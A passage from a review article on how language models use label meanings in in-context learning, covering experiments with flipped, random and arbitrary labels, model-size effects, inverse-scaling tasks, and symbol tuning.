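Yoo and colleagues recognised this problem and repeated the test on unbalanced datasets, using prompts with equal numbers of each label. Sensitivity fell but was still 0.189 for GPT-NeoX and 0.308 for GPT-J. So label frequencies explain part of the effect of wrong labels, but probably not all.

Yoo and colleagues disagreed with Min and colleagues partly because of choices that look minor. Wrong labels hardly matter in one of Yoo and colleagues' plots, which uses the channel method and five datasets, but matter a lot in another, which uses the direct method and all 17 datasets. The plots also use different measures of performance. Datasets with a sensitivity below 0.1 tended to be ones the models could barely do even with correct labels. Including them in an average makes wrong labels look less harmful than they are on tasks the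 model can do.

The sensitivity also rose as the number of examples went from 1 to 16, and fell when the prompt described the task more fully, for instance by asking whether a review was positive or negative. This makes sense if the model combines evidence from the examples with what it already expects, because a clear description strengthens that expectation.

Yoo and colleagues then came closer to the replacement test by replacing the labels with letters, numbers or random words while keeping the examples correctly grouped. The models did better with these than with ordinary labels assigned at random, so they could learn at least part of a mapping without using the label's meaning. Letters and numbers worked better than random words, possibly because random words have misleading associations.

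Neither set of experiments showed a model adopting a mapping that contradicted its labels. GPT-J scored 49.4% with all-wrong labels because it had almost stopped distinguishing good reviews from bad ones, not because it was halfway to reversing its answers. Its macro-F1, a score that gives both classes equal weight, was only 33.7%, and a model that gives every review the same label gets about 33%.

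### Flipped labels and model size

Wei and colleagues looked for a full reversal in larger models. The group, mostly from Google, included Albert Webson, who had earlier studied whether models understand the prompts used in fine-tuning.

Wei and colleagues chose seven tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews, judging the sentiment of financial news, separating subjective from objective sentences, sorting questions by type, spotting duplicate questions, judging entailment, and detecting hate speech. They tested five families of models: GPT-3, InstructGPT and Codex from OpenAI, and PaLM and Flan-PaLM from Google. PaLM provides the cleanest test of size because its versions, with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights, had the same training data. OpenAI hadn't published the sizes of its InstructGPT and Codex models, so the researchers assumed an order from the models' names.

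Prompts normally contained 16 examples per class, or 32 for a task with two classes, twice as many as Min and colleagues used. Each dataset contributed 100 test items, so a single score near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points. Wei and colleagues accepted this because they were interested in large differences in behaviour.

In the flipped-label experiment, they reversed a growing share of the labels in the prompt but left the correct answers to the test items alone. Suppose a model gets a share $a$ of the items right with normal labels. If it follows the flipped examples on a share $f$ of the items and uses the words' ordinary meaning on the rest, its expected accuracy is:

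$$(1-f)\,a + f\,(1-a)$$

A model with 80% accuracy would drop to 20% if it followed the flipped examples every time. A model that scores below 50% is therefore following the examples more often than the labels' ordinary meaning. A score of exactly 50% is harder to interpret, because the model might follow each about half the time, guess at random, or give the same answer to everything, as GPT-J nearly did.

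The accuracy of text-davinci-002, an InstructGPT model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, which by this formula corresponds to following the flipped examples on roughly 84% of the items. The accuracy of PaLM models fell as low as 31%. Smaller models' accuracy stayed fairly flat as more labels were flipped, and often never dropped below chance. Wei and colleagues concluded that only large models can override a semantic prior. They found this notable because larger models presumably have stronger priors to override.

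GPT-3 doesn't fit this account well. All four versions stayed near chance when every label was flipped, including davinci, which has 175 billion weights. Wei and colleagues counted davinci as a "small" model because it behaved like one, although it is almost three times the size of the middle PaLM model. That makes the claim about size partly circular. The comparison within PaLM avoids this problem but includes only three models.

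Davinci's weak performance on some tasks may be part of the reason. It scored at chance on duplicate questions and entailment even with correct labels, so its results on those tasks can't show whether it would follow reversed ones. GPT-3 could follow strange mappings in other settings. In an experiment by Frieda Rong, described in the Stanford AI Lab post, it learned almost perfectly to label sports as animals and vegetables as sports.

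Smaller models could also follow flipped labels on some tasks. When models had to separate subjective from objective sentences, flipping the labels lowered accuracy for every model in every family, and Wei and colleagues couldn't explain why. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* later found that even models with just over a billion weights learned flipped labels from examples.

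The models tested in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, which have up to 12 billion weights, sometimes gave the flipped answer, even though the paper reports an "override rate" of exactly zero. The rate is zero because it counts only answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which no answer can do. An 8-billion-weight Llama model, shown eight flipped examples, gave the flipped answer for 52.6% of the reviews in SST-2, about the same as a coin toss.

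### "Foo" and "bar"

Flipped labels test whether a model can follow examples that contradict a label's usual meaning, while arbitrary labels test whether it can do the task when the labels have no relevant meaning. When Wei and colleagues replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", small models lost more accuracy than large ones and gained less from extra examples.

The difficulty of the task mattered a great deal. Even small models could learn arbitrary labels well enough to beat chance on film reviews, financial news, question types and subjective sentences. The smallest InstructGPT model reached 80% on film reviews with "foo" and "bar" as the labels.

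Entailment was much harder. With eight examples per class, PaLM-8B and PaLM-62B stayed around chance on RTE, and only PaLM-540B did well. In the Codex family, the two smaller models were around chance and the largest, code-davinci-002, scored above 80%. One likely reason is that a model has to work out from the examples alone that "foo" and "bar" depend on how two sentences relate to each other, not on their topic or tone. On hate speech, PaLM improved sharply at a smaller size, between 8 and 62 billion weights.

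The mappings that small models learned also transferred poorly to another dataset. In one experiment, the examples in the prompt came from Rotten Tomatoes, a film review site, and the reviews to classify came from SST-2. The smallest InstructGPT model's accuracy fell from 80% to 44%, which is below chance, while text-davinci-001's fell only from 93% to 92%. The small model may have learned something about the particular examples instead of a general link between sentiment and the new labels.

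Wei and colleagues checked that the result didn't depend on the words "foo" and "bar". They used numbers, letters and fruit names as labels for code-davinci-002, and also swapped which class each label stood for. Accuracy usually stayed about the same, and natural labels had no consistent advantage. On tasks it could do, and with at least 32 examples, this model hardly needed the meaning of the labels to reach its usual score.

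Other words in the prompt could still hurt performance. The smallest Codex model did worse with arbitrary labels on film reviews when the prompt used "Review" and "Sentiment" instead of the neutral "Input" and "Output". Task-related prompts also lowered its performance on question types and entailment. The largest Codex model was mostly unaffected. Wei and colleagues suggest that task-related words lead a small model to rely on what it has already learned about the task, which doesn't help when the answers have to be "foo" or "bar".

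They also tried a task with almost no language in it. The model saw lists of 16 numbers and had to learn to predict whether a hidden weighted sum of them exceeded a threshold. Code-davinci-002 beat chance by 19 points, and the smaller Codex models by no more than 9. The PaLM models could only be tested on lists of up to eight numbers, and their size made little difference. Code-davinci-002's advantage may therefore have come from something other than size, such as its training data, and the same could be true of its results with ordinary text.

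### Instruction tuning improved one ability and weakened another

Flan-PaLM is PaLM after instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on many tasks phrased as instructions. Some of the training prompts included worked examples, and the answers used natural labels. This training could make a model better at learning from examples, and could also make it rely more on what the labels mean. Either change would improve scores on ordinary tests, so Wei and colleagues used arbitrary and flipped labels to tell the two changes apart.

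Flan-PaLM did better with arbitrary labels. The 8-billion-weight version beat the corresponding PaLM model by 9.6 points on average, nearly matching PaLM-62B. It was 28 points ahead on film reviews but 23 points behind at telling subjective sentences from objective ones. With only one example per class, Flan-PaLM scored close to 0% on most datasets, possibly because it didn't yet answer with "foo" or "bar" at all.

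With flipped labels, however, Flan-PaLM was more accurate than the corresponding PaLM model on every dataset, which in this test means that it followed the flipped examples less often. Even when every label in the prompt was flipped, no Flan-PaLM model's accuracy fell below chance, whereas PaLM's had fallen as low as 31%. Wei and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning had made the models better at learning mappings but had strengthened their use of semantic priors even more.

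Instruction tuning could produce both results because it trains a model to find the rule in a set of examples, but only where the rule agrees with the labels' ordinary meaning. The model gets no training in choosing between the two when they conflict. The experiment doesn't establish this explanation, and Wei and colleagues leave open whether instruction tuning strengthened the models' priors or only made the models rely more on the priors they already had.

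The result may also not apply to every kind of instruction training. Text-davinci-002 belonged to a family trained to follow instructions, and it followed flipped labels better than PaLM did. Wei and colleagues couldn't compare it with a version without this training, because OpenAI hadn't disclosed which base model it came from or what else had changed between the two.

### What larger models gained

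The experiments support the claim that some larger models could set a label's meaning aside when the prompt contained enough examples that contradicted it, or when the label had no useful meaning. They don't show that small models use the meaning of labels and large models ignore it. Wei and colleagues write that they don't dispute that models can benefit greatly from semantic priors, and they describe their results as consistent with those of Min and colleagues for models up to davinci.

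When Wei and colleagues scored models by agreement with the examples, the models almost always did better with "foo" and "bar" as labels than with flipped labels. Both tests require learning a mapping between two strings and two classes, so flipped labels would be no harder for large models if they ignored what labels mean. The gap was largest for medium-sized models. It reached 74 points on film reviews for text-curie-001, which learned the arbitrary mapping well but mostly failed to learn the one that contradicted the labels' meanings. The gap was smaller, but still present, for the largest models.

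The experiments also don't show what a large model relies on when its labels are normal, because the examples and the label words then support the same answer. Code-davinci-002 scored about as well when the labels were names of fruit as when they were natural, but this shows only that it could do the task without the labels' meaning when it had dozens of examples.

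## 2023 to 2026: how far the effect of model size holds

Wei and colleagues found that larger models were better at setting aside a label's usual meaning, but most of their models were closed, and each score came from only 100 test items. Later researchers ran similar tests on open models, with more test items and sometimes many more examples in the prompt. They mostly confirmed that large models are better at learning new mappings. They also found that in some setups small models can follow flipped labels, that large models keep some preference for the usual meaning, and that larger models can do worse when a prompt simply states a new meaning.

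### Recognising a task and learning a new one

Pan and colleagues measured task recognition and task learning separately, using three kinds of prompt. The first had natural wording and correct labels, so both abilities could help. The second kept the wording but drew each label at random from the usual list, so only recognition could help. The third replaced the labels with symbols such as 0 and 1 and removed any wording that hinted at the task, so the model had to learn the mapping from the examples.

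The experiments covered 14 models from the GPT-3, OPT and LLaMA families, with 350 million to 175 billion weights, on 16 classification datasets. Scores with random labels stayed roughly flat as models got larger and prompts got longer. Even the smallest GPT-3 model scored about 10 points above chance with eight random-label examples. Scores with abstract symbols rose with both model size and the number of examples. Small models mostly did worse with symbols than with random natural labels, while the largest models, given 32 examples, did much better with symbols.

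With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model, davinci, did as well with abstract symbols as with correct natural labels. The same model stayed near chance when Wei and colleagues flipped the labels. It could apparently learn a new mapping, but not one that contradicted what the labels normally mean. The same model can therefore count as "large" in a test with neutral symbols and "small" in a test with flipped labels.

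Recognition may keep improving with size even though the scores for random labels stay flat. A larger model may recognise the task better but also be influenced more by the wrong labels, and the two effects could cancel out. Pan and colleagues also point out that a model might learn abstract symbols by linking them to familiar concepts. If it works out that 1 means "positive" and then judges sentiment as usual, it has only learned a new label for a task it already knew. That would fit their finding that symbols helped less on entailment, where the models were weaker to begin with, than on sentiment.

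### Flipped labels leave models less certain

Accuracy records only which label gets the highest probability. A model that gives the right label 95% and one that gives it 60% are equally accurate on that item. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, therefore also tracked log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, and entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the labels:

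$$H = -\sum_y p(y)\ln p(y)$$

With two labels, entropy is 0.20 for a 95–5 split and 0.67 for a 60–40 split. Its maximum is 0.69, for an even split.

Kossen and colleagues also found a way to get a model's whole learning curve from a single run. A language model predicts every token in its prompt, including the labels of the examples, from the tokens before it. Its prediction for the 30th label therefore shows what it has learned from the first 29 examples. They used this method on Llama and Falcon models with 7 to 70 billion weights, filling each prompt with as many examples as the model could take.

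Random labels hurt performance more than Kossen and colleagues would have expected from the work of Min and colleagues. The log-likelihood of Llama 2 70B, their most capable model, fell on all nine tasks. Some smaller Falcon models kept nearly the same accuracy on film reviews but became less certain, a change that accuracy alone doesn't measure. The models also learned to identify which of two of the paper's researchers had written a private message. Those messages can't have been in the pretraining data, so the models must have learned the mapping from the prompt.

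With flipped labels, models learned to answer against the usual meaning, and their accuracy rose above chance. But they stayed less certain than with normal labels, and the difference levelled off instead of shrinking as the prompt grew. Models learned arbitrary labels, such as "A", more slowly than normal labels but faster than flipped ones, and it made no difference whether "A" stood for "positive" or "negative". Telling the model that the labels were flipped helped at first, but made no difference once it had seen enough examples.

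Kossen and colleagues concluded that their results contradict both halves of Wei and colleagues' claim. Small models do change their predictions when they see flipped labels, and large models don't fully override what they learned in pretraining. The second conclusion depends on a stricter standard than the one Wei and colleagues used. They counted a model as overriding its prior if its accuracy fell well below chance, which can happen even when the model is still uncertain about its predictions.

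Larger models didn't consistently show a smaller rise in uncertainty when the labels were flipped, either. On film reviews, flipping the labels raised entropy by 0.52 in the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model and by only 0.17 in the 70-billion-weight one. On financial news, the increase was 0.40 for both, and on news topics it was 0.75 for the smaller model and 1.00 for the larger. This may be partly because larger models are more certain with normal labels, so they have more certainty to lose.

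The plateau might also disappear with longer prompts. Kossen and colleagues couldn't add more examples because they had already reached the models' input limit, but later models accept much longer inputs. Liu cites 2024 work by Agarwal and colleagues as evidence that prompts with many examples can overcome biases from pretraining. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* cites the same work for the compatible point that smaller models struggle even with hundreds of examples.

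### Can small models reverse their labels?

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* argues that models with 1 to 12 billion weights can't reverse their labels at all. Its models come from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families, and its eight datasets include sentiment, entailment, paraphrase, hate speech and news topics. Because its override rate is zero by definition, the share of answers that match the flipped label is more informative. For an 8-billion-weight Llama model with eight examples, the results were:

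| Dataset | Accuracy, correct examples | Accuracy, flipped examples | Answers matching the flipped label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews, 2 classes) | 92.5% | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| IMDB (film reviews, 2 classes) | 93.7% | 48.4% | 51.6% |
| MNLI (entailment, 3 classes) | 77.6% | 58.9% | 27.0% |
| AG News (topics, 4 classes) | 85.6% | 43.9% | 20.8% |

On tasks with three or four classes, the model gave the flipped answer less often than random guessing would. On AG News, about 35% of its answers matched neither the true label nor the flipped one, so the examples disrupted the usual mapping without teaching the new one.

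However, the experiment stopped at eight examples, a quarter of what Wei and colleagues used for tasks with two classes, and the effect of flipped examples was still growing. On sentiment, they lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points with one example and by more than 40 points with eight. The prompt also asked the model to classify each review as positive or negative, which reinforces the usual meaning of the labels.

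*Seeing the Unseen*, the 2026 work on illicit promotion, gives good reason to think that eight examples were too few. It tested a slightly older version of the 7-billion-weight Mistral model that *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* used. The model had to label posts and search results as "illicit" or "benign". With fewer than 16 examples, it did poorly when the two labels were swapped. With 32 or more, it did about as well with swapped labels as with normal ones.

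This doesn't prove that the model learned a general rule for swapping the words. The best-performing set-up in that work fills the prompt with examples similar to the text being classified. If the label experiment also used such examples, the model could often have succeeded by copying the label of the most similar one. "Illicit" and "benign" may also be easier to swap than "positive" and "negative", which reviewers use far more often.

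*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* reports success with even smaller models, but its figures show the gain over a prompt with no examples. Without examples, a model that knows the task scores well below chance, because the flipped label counts as correct. A model that rose from 20% to 45% on a two-class task would gain 25 points and still favour the usual meaning. The result shows that flipped examples influence small models, but not that they adopt the flipped mapping.

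### Labels that override meaning

Liu's *In-Context Fixation* seems to contradict the idea that small models are tied to the meaning of their labels. In its main experiment, all eight examples in the prompt had the label "cat", and the model was then given descriptions of a dog to label. Six models of 0.8 to 8 billion weights ranked "dog" above "cat" at most 12% of the time. When both labels were equally common in the examples, the models did so 51% to 86% of the time. Liu also tested one model with sixteen examples instead of eight, and it did no better.

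A model could easily follow Liu's examples but fail to follow flipped labels. Liu's examples only require it to repeat "cat", whatever the description says, while flipped labels require it to read each review, judge it and then give the opposite word.

Both results could arise if a model chooses only among labels that appear in the examples, and does so partly by their usual meaning. If every example is labelled "cat", that is the only option. If "positive" and "negative" both appear, their usual meanings can still push the model towards the ordinary answer. One of Liu's variations fits this account. When seven examples were labelled "cat" and one "dog", the 8-billion-weight Qwen model preferred "dog" 42% of the time, compared with 0% when all eight were labelled "cat".

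The position of an example matters too. One corrective example at the end of Liu's prompt raised accuracy from 0% to 100%, while the same example at the beginning had no effect. Kossen and colleagues found a weaker effect in larger models. When the prompt contained equal numbers of normal and flipped examples, the models' predictions favoured whichever kind came last. An experiment that mixes flipped and normal labels may therefore partly measure the effect of their order.

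### Abstract labels work less well with many classes

In *Seeing the Unseen*, abstract labels such as 0 and 1 eventually worked as well as the real words on the two-class task. They never did on the 13-class task, whose classes were harmless content and twelve kinds of illicit promotion, such as gambling, weapons and data theft. Even there, examples with abstract labels worked better than a prompt with no examples.

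This may be because 13 arbitrary pairings are harder to learn than two, and also because each class has fewer examples. A prompt with 32 examples has, on average, 16 per class when there are two classes and fewer than three when there are 13. Some classes may have no example. The model can still use a name like "gambling" for such a class, but not an arbitrary code, and this may account for some of the advantage of real names. An experiment with 16 examples for each of the 13 classes would help separate the two explanations.

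### Where larger models did worse

The experiments with flipped labels suggest that larger models are more flexible about what words mean, but two studies from 2023 found that they are less flexible when the prompt gives a new meaning directly.

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) takes its evidence from a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. Xudong Shen created Redefine, one of the eleven winning tasks. A typical prompt redefines π as 462, and the model must choose whether the first digit of π is 4, which follows the new definition, or 3, which follows the usual one. People had no trouble with the questions.

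In every model series that McKenzie and colleagues tested, the largest model did worse on Redefine than the smallest. All the smallest models beat chance, but more than half of the largest, including Google's PaLM and DeepMind's Chinchilla, did not. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on what they learned in pretraining and less on the prompt.

The smallest models may not have used the new definition, though. The number 462 is in the prompt and starts with a 4, so a model that tends to repeat recent text would often pick the right answer. A larger model has learned the usual value of π, which favors 3. The drop in scores could therefore come from this competing answer rather than from larger models being worse at using definitions.

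Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, ran a similar test with computer code. In Python, `len` gives the length of its input and `print` displays it. A programmer can swap the two names with one line at the top of a program, after which `len(print(x))` does what `print(len(x))` normally does. The researchers took 1,000 functions from GitHub, swapped two built-in names in each, and compared the probability that language models assigned to the original code, which was now wrong, with the probability they assigned to the corrected code.

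Every model in this comparison gave the wrong code a higher probability than the correct code, so accuracy was zero at all sizes. In the GPT-3 and OPT families, larger models favoured the wrong code more strongly. Models trained mainly on code showed little change with size. OpenAI's larger Codex model favoured the wrong code less strongly than the smaller one, but with only two sizes to compare, the difference could be chance. In a separate test, chat models saw both versions of the code and had to pick one. Anthropic's early Claude models were right 10% to 18% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were right less than 4% of the time.

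One likely reason for the contrast with flipped labels is that Wei and colleagues gave their models up to 32 worked examples of the new use, while the prompts in these two tests stated it once. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022), a single worked example either stopped the decline or made performance recover in the largest models on all eleven contest tasks. Performance on six of the tasks recovered in large models even without an example. PaLM scored at or below chance on Redefine, which suggests that any recovery on that task was incomplete.

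Examples may not solve the problem with code, however. Miceli-Barone and colleagues tried a few prompts with two worked examples on GPT-3.5, and the model still gave the wrong continuation.

Instruction tuning also made some of these failures worse. In another contest task, models had to repeat a sentence exactly, including its spelling mistakes. Larger models tended to correct the mistakes, and performance fell more steeply with size in two series that had extra training from human feedback. On the Python task, OpenAI's instruction-trained models did worse than the base GPT-3 models. Similarly, Wei and colleagues found that Flan-PaLM followed flipped examples less often than PaLM.

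### Why would size matter?

A larger model has learned more about how people use words, which makes a word's usual meaning harder to overcome. It's also better at finding patterns in a prompt, which makes a new meaning easier to learn. Which effect is stronger could depend on how much evidence the prompt contains. This would explain why larger models did worse with one stated definition and better with dozens of examples, but not how the two abilities develop.

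In *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024) offer a mathematical explanation. They study a highly simplified model with one attention layer, which learns to predict a number from several input features. The model's "size" is the number of features it can use. They prove that the best small model keeps only the most important features, while a larger model also uses less important ones.

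Suppose the important features contain everything needed to predict the answer. Enlarging the model from $r$ to $r'$ features then increases its average squared error by approximately

$$\frac{r'-r}{M}\left(S+\sigma^2\right)$$

where $M$ is the number of examples in the prompt, $S$ is the strength of the true signal, and $\sigma^2$ is the amount of random error in the labels. In a short prompt, irrelevant features will match the labels to some extent by accident, and the larger model treats these accidents as information. With $S=\sigma^2=1$ and 16 examples, going from 4 features to 12 adds 1 to the error. With 160 examples, it adds only 0.1.

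A second simplified model, with several attention heads, gives a similar result. If 2 of 8 features are important, the small model picks up half as much irrelevant variation as the large one.

To check the theory, Shi and colleagues gave Llama models of up to 70 billion weights prompts with 16 examples each, and flipped a growing share of the labels. Larger models lost more accuracy, and smaller ones seldom fell below chance, much as Wei and colleagues had found. The effect was similar or stronger in models without instruction tuning. When Shi and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence to each example, a model with 13 billion weights mostly ignored it, while the one with 70 billion took both sentences into account.

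The theory explains sensitivity to random label errors better than it explains how models respond to reversed labels. When every label is flipped, the labels still follow a consistent rule, but with the opposite sign. The simplified model favors neither sign because its training tasks include both equally often, so even a small version would learn the reversed rule. Real small models mostly didn't, and to explain that, the theory would need to include a semantic prior.

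Another approach is to trace where information about the labels goes as a language model processes its prompt in a series of layers. In *Label Words are Anchors*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) found that the positions of label words collect information from the example text in early layers, and that later layers use those positions to choose an answer.

Researchers stopped label words in GPT2-XL (1.5 billion weights) and GPT-J (6 billion) from receiving information from the text before them. Doing this in the first five layers changed the models' answers substantially. Doing it in the last five had almost no effect, and neither did cutting off random other words. In later layers, the more a model attended to a label's position, the more likely it was to give that label as its answer.

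Information can also flow through the label positions when the labels are arbitrary. When Wang, Li and colleagues replaced "negative" and "positive" with A and B, GPT2-XL and GPT-J performed close to chance, so they switched to a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model. It reached 83.0% on film reviews with eight examples per class, and information flowed through the label positions as it had with meaningful labels. Small models have this route too, but apparently can't use it well when the label has no helpful meaning. The experiment doesn't show what the larger model does differently.

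Liu studied conflicts between the examples in a prompt and the usual meaning of their labels by reading out the answer that a 1-billion-weight Llama model favoured at each layer. Even when every example had the label "cat", the middle layers favoured "dog" for descriptions of dogs nearly 100% of the time. A few layers later, this fell to 0%. The model had evidently worked out the ordinary answer before the labels in the prompt displaced it. This suggests that a model can follow the examples without erasing the usual meaning, which may help to explain why the models that Kossen and colleagues tested stayed uncertain with flipped labels.

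The two abilities may also interfere with each other during training. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, measured task recognition and task learning at different points in pretraining and found that they competed. The stronger the competition, the worse the models did at in-context learning. An adaptive combination of two small models outperformed a single model more than twice as large. If this holds generally, some of the apparent effect of size may depend on how well a model balances the two abilities.

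### Newer models and reasoning

Llama 3, released in 2024, still showed the reverse effect of size in one experiment. *Code over Words* (2026) gave models game rules that contradicted the usual meanings of words. When the rules were in ordinary English, the 70-billion-weight model relied on the usual meanings more than the 8-billion-weight model did. The larger model did better when the rules were in code, as values assigned to variables. It scored −0.18 with English and +0.29 with code, on a scale where lower scores mean stronger reliance on the usual meanings.

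*Code over Words* explains this by saying that code strips words of their associations. That explanation must be incomplete, because the swapped Python names were also in code and still misled every model. But names like `len` and `print` have strong associations within Python, so code may help only when its names don't already have a fixed use.

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and could use those steps to identify and apply a new definition. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested several of them on Redefine with different lengths of reasoning. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini each performed about the same at all lengths, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 improved with longer reasoning.

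Those results are encouraging, but they compare different amounts of reasoning in the same model rather than models of different sizes. Redefine also states the new meaning explicitly, while a prompt with flipped labels does not. The flipped examples could contain mistakes or follow an unusual rule, and good reasoning could support either interpretation.

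## 2023 to 2026: training models to accept arbitrary labels

People who label text often use ordinary words in their own way. *GoLLIE* (Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2023) points out that one well-known collection of news text counts pronouns as mentions of a "person" and another doesn't. A model that relies on the usual meaning of "person" can't match both. It would do better to take the label's meaning from the definition or examples in the prompt. Larger models could only partly do this, and instruction tuning had made PaLM follow flipped labels less often, so several groups tried to train models to do it directly.

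### How symbol tuning works

Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, fine-tuned models on prompts with no instructions or familiar label words, so the models had to learn from the examples which labels go with which inputs. Jerry Wei had also led the earlier experiments with flipped labels.

The researchers took at most 25,000 examples from each of 22 public classification datasets, including entailment, sentiment, paraphrase and news topics. Each training prompt included two to ten examples per class and no instruction. Throughout each prompt, they replaced each class's label with a single random symbol from a pool of about 30,000 numbers, letter strings and English words.

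Symbol tuning depended on that consistency. In a shuffled-label control, the researchers drew a new symbol for every example, so there was no mapping to learn. Models trained this way did no better with arbitrary labels than models with no symbol tuning, and sometimes did worse.

The models were three sizes of the instruction-tuned Flan-PaLM (8, 62 and 540 billion parameters) and a 62-billion-parameter version with longer pretraining. Training took only 4,000 steps for the smaller models and 1,000 for the largest.

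### Results on unseen tasks

The main test used eleven classification tasks that appeared in neither the instruction tuning nor the symbol tuning, with four examples per class. The arbitrary labels were also new to the models. Average accuracy before and after symbol tuning was as follows, where guessing would give 42.4%:

| Model | Normal labels, with instruction | Normal labels, no instruction | Arbitrary labels, with instruction | Arbitrary labels, no instruction |
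|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 63.9 → 57.6 | 61.6 → 54.3 | 42.4 → 58.2 | 44.2 → 52.8 |
| 62B | 74.3 → 75.5 | 70.0 → 70.8 | 57.0 → 71.4 | 50.5 → 60.3 |
| 62B, longer pretraining | 77.3 → 78.9 | 70.3 → 74.5 | 56.3 → 71.8 | 51.0 → 62.1 |
| 540B | 82.2 → 84.4 | 77.4 → 78.8 | 70.7 → 80.0 | 58.1 → 63.6 |

When tested with arbitrary labels, every model did better after symbol tuning, and the tuned 8B model outperformed the untuned 62B model. The gains were larger when the prompt included an instruction, such as to label a tweet by whether it contains hate speech, even though symbol tuning had used no instructions. The tuned models evidently still used descriptions of the task, at least when examples came with them.

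Symbol tuning also helped with tasks that have no class labels, such as working out from four examples that the rule is to remove the last item from a list. Scores on 20 list tasks rose by 18.2 points for the 8B model, 11.1 for the 62B model and 3.6 for the 540B model. On puzzles about strings of 0s and 1s, the gains were 15.3, 15.3 and 4.7 points.

Some of this improvement could come from extra training of any kind, so Wei and colleagues also gave the models the same number of extra instruction-tuning steps. This usually helped much less than symbol tuning. The exception was the 62B model with longer pretraining. Its score on the list tasks rose from 54.7% to 65.0% with more instruction tuning and to 70.2% with symbol tuning, so most of its gain didn't depend on the symbols.

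### What symbol tuning restored

The flipped-label test covered the six tasks with two classes and counted the flipped label as correct. Before symbol tuning, the four models scored between 20.7% and 27.3%, because they mostly kept to the usual meanings. Afterwards they scored between 53.0% and 62.3%, about the same as or better than PaLM models without instruction tuning. Symbol tuning therefore restored the ability to follow flipped labels, which instruction tuning had weakened, even though the symbol-tuning data contained no flipped labels.

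The restored ability was still limited. The 540B model scored 54.7%. Given its accuracy with normal labels, this means it followed the flipped examples on about 56% of the items, up from roughly 10%. Wei and colleagues note that average performance was not significantly better than guessing.

The choice of symbols made a large difference. With flipped labels, the 62B model scored 23.8% before training, 30.7% after training only on numbers, 33.5% after training on letter strings, and 54.2% after training on English words. Learning that numbers can stand for anything apparently doesn't teach a model to treat a word like "positive" the same way.

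Training on words also seems to have caused the smallest model's drop in accuracy. With normal labels and instructions, the 8B model's accuracy fell from 63.9% to 60.6% after training on words alone but rose to 66.9% after training on numbers. At this size, training the model to ignore a word's usual meaning also made it worse at using that meaning when it was helpful.

### Changing the definitions in every batch

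Symbol tuning conveys a label's new meaning through examples alone. *Spoken Language Understanding on Unseen Tasks With In-Context Learning* (Agrawal and Ganapathy, 2025) used written definitions as well as examples. The model was SALMONN, which has 13 billion parameters and accepts speech and text. Each prompt contained an instruction, a definition of every class, up to five written examples and a recording to classify.

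They kept the ordinary class names but shuffled the definitions among them in every training batch. Each batch held a single recording. In one batch "neutral" might mean any hint of approval or happiness, and in the next any hint of criticism or sadness. The examples and the correct answer followed that batch's definitions. At test time, the class names had their normal definitions.

Agrawal and Ganapathy compared this with regular fine-tuning, in which the names and definitions stayed fixed, and with a version of symbol tuning that used names like "alpha" and "beta". The table gives results on tasks the model hadn't trained on. The scores are F1, which combines how many of the model's labels are right with how many of the true labels it finds:

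| Trained on → tested on | Examples in prompt | No fine-tuning | Regular | Arbitrary names | Permuted definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment → purpose of bank-call remarks | 0 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 3.8 |
| | 5 | 12.5 | 19.3 | 22.6 | 47.0 |
| Purpose of remarks → sentiment | 0 | 36.2 | 34.5 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| | 5 | 28.3 | 42.3 | 45.1 | 45.8 |
| Sentiment → named entities | 0 | 0.4 | 7.9 | 4.1 | 8.3 |
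| | 5 | 1.1 | 11.4 | 17.3 | 21.5 |

With five examples, permuting the definitions worked best on all three unseen tasks, and on the bank calls it more than doubled the score of regular fine-tuning. Without examples, it scored at most 3 points higher than regular fine-tuning. The model may therefore have learned mainly to use examples, even though its training varied the definitions.

This is more likely because Agrawal and Ganapathy chose the examples worded most like the recording, and the model could often copy those examples' labels. In a study of political texts, *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found that on two of three datasets, simply taking the most common label among the retrieved examples gave 74% to 93% of the improvement that a language model got from those examples.

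### Assigning special tokens at random

*Koa-decision* (Dai, Pentyala and colleagues, 2026) added up to 500 new tokens to a model's vocabulary so that the model could classify a request by producing a single token, which is much faster than writing out a class name. The prompt lists the classes, each with one of the new tokens beside its name or description, and the model answers with the matching token.

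During training, the researchers randomly changed which token stood for which class from one example to the next, so a model could find the right token only by reading the list in the prompt. They checked this by testing a 27-billion-weight Gemma model on 30 kinds of intention in conversations, such as complaining or apologising, with a new random assignment of tokens for each of ten runs. Accuracy averaged 61.6%, compared with 62.7% for the assignment in their main test.

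Both figures come from the model trained with random assignments. Dai and colleagues report that models trained with fixed tokens tended to memorise them and failed on new assignments. They give no scores for those models, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

The gain on unseen tasks is also hard to judge. One version scored 85.5% at sorting requests to a company's chatbot, about two points below the best commercial model. But after the training, a 24-billion-weight Mistral model improved from 78.1% to 81.9% on tweet topics, while falling from 74.7% to 70.9% on banking questions and from 78.4% to 68.7% on a set of requests in six languages. Dai and colleagues attribute the last drop to training only on English, but that can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy on the English requests also fell by about 10 points.

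### A label can be arbitrary while its definition matters

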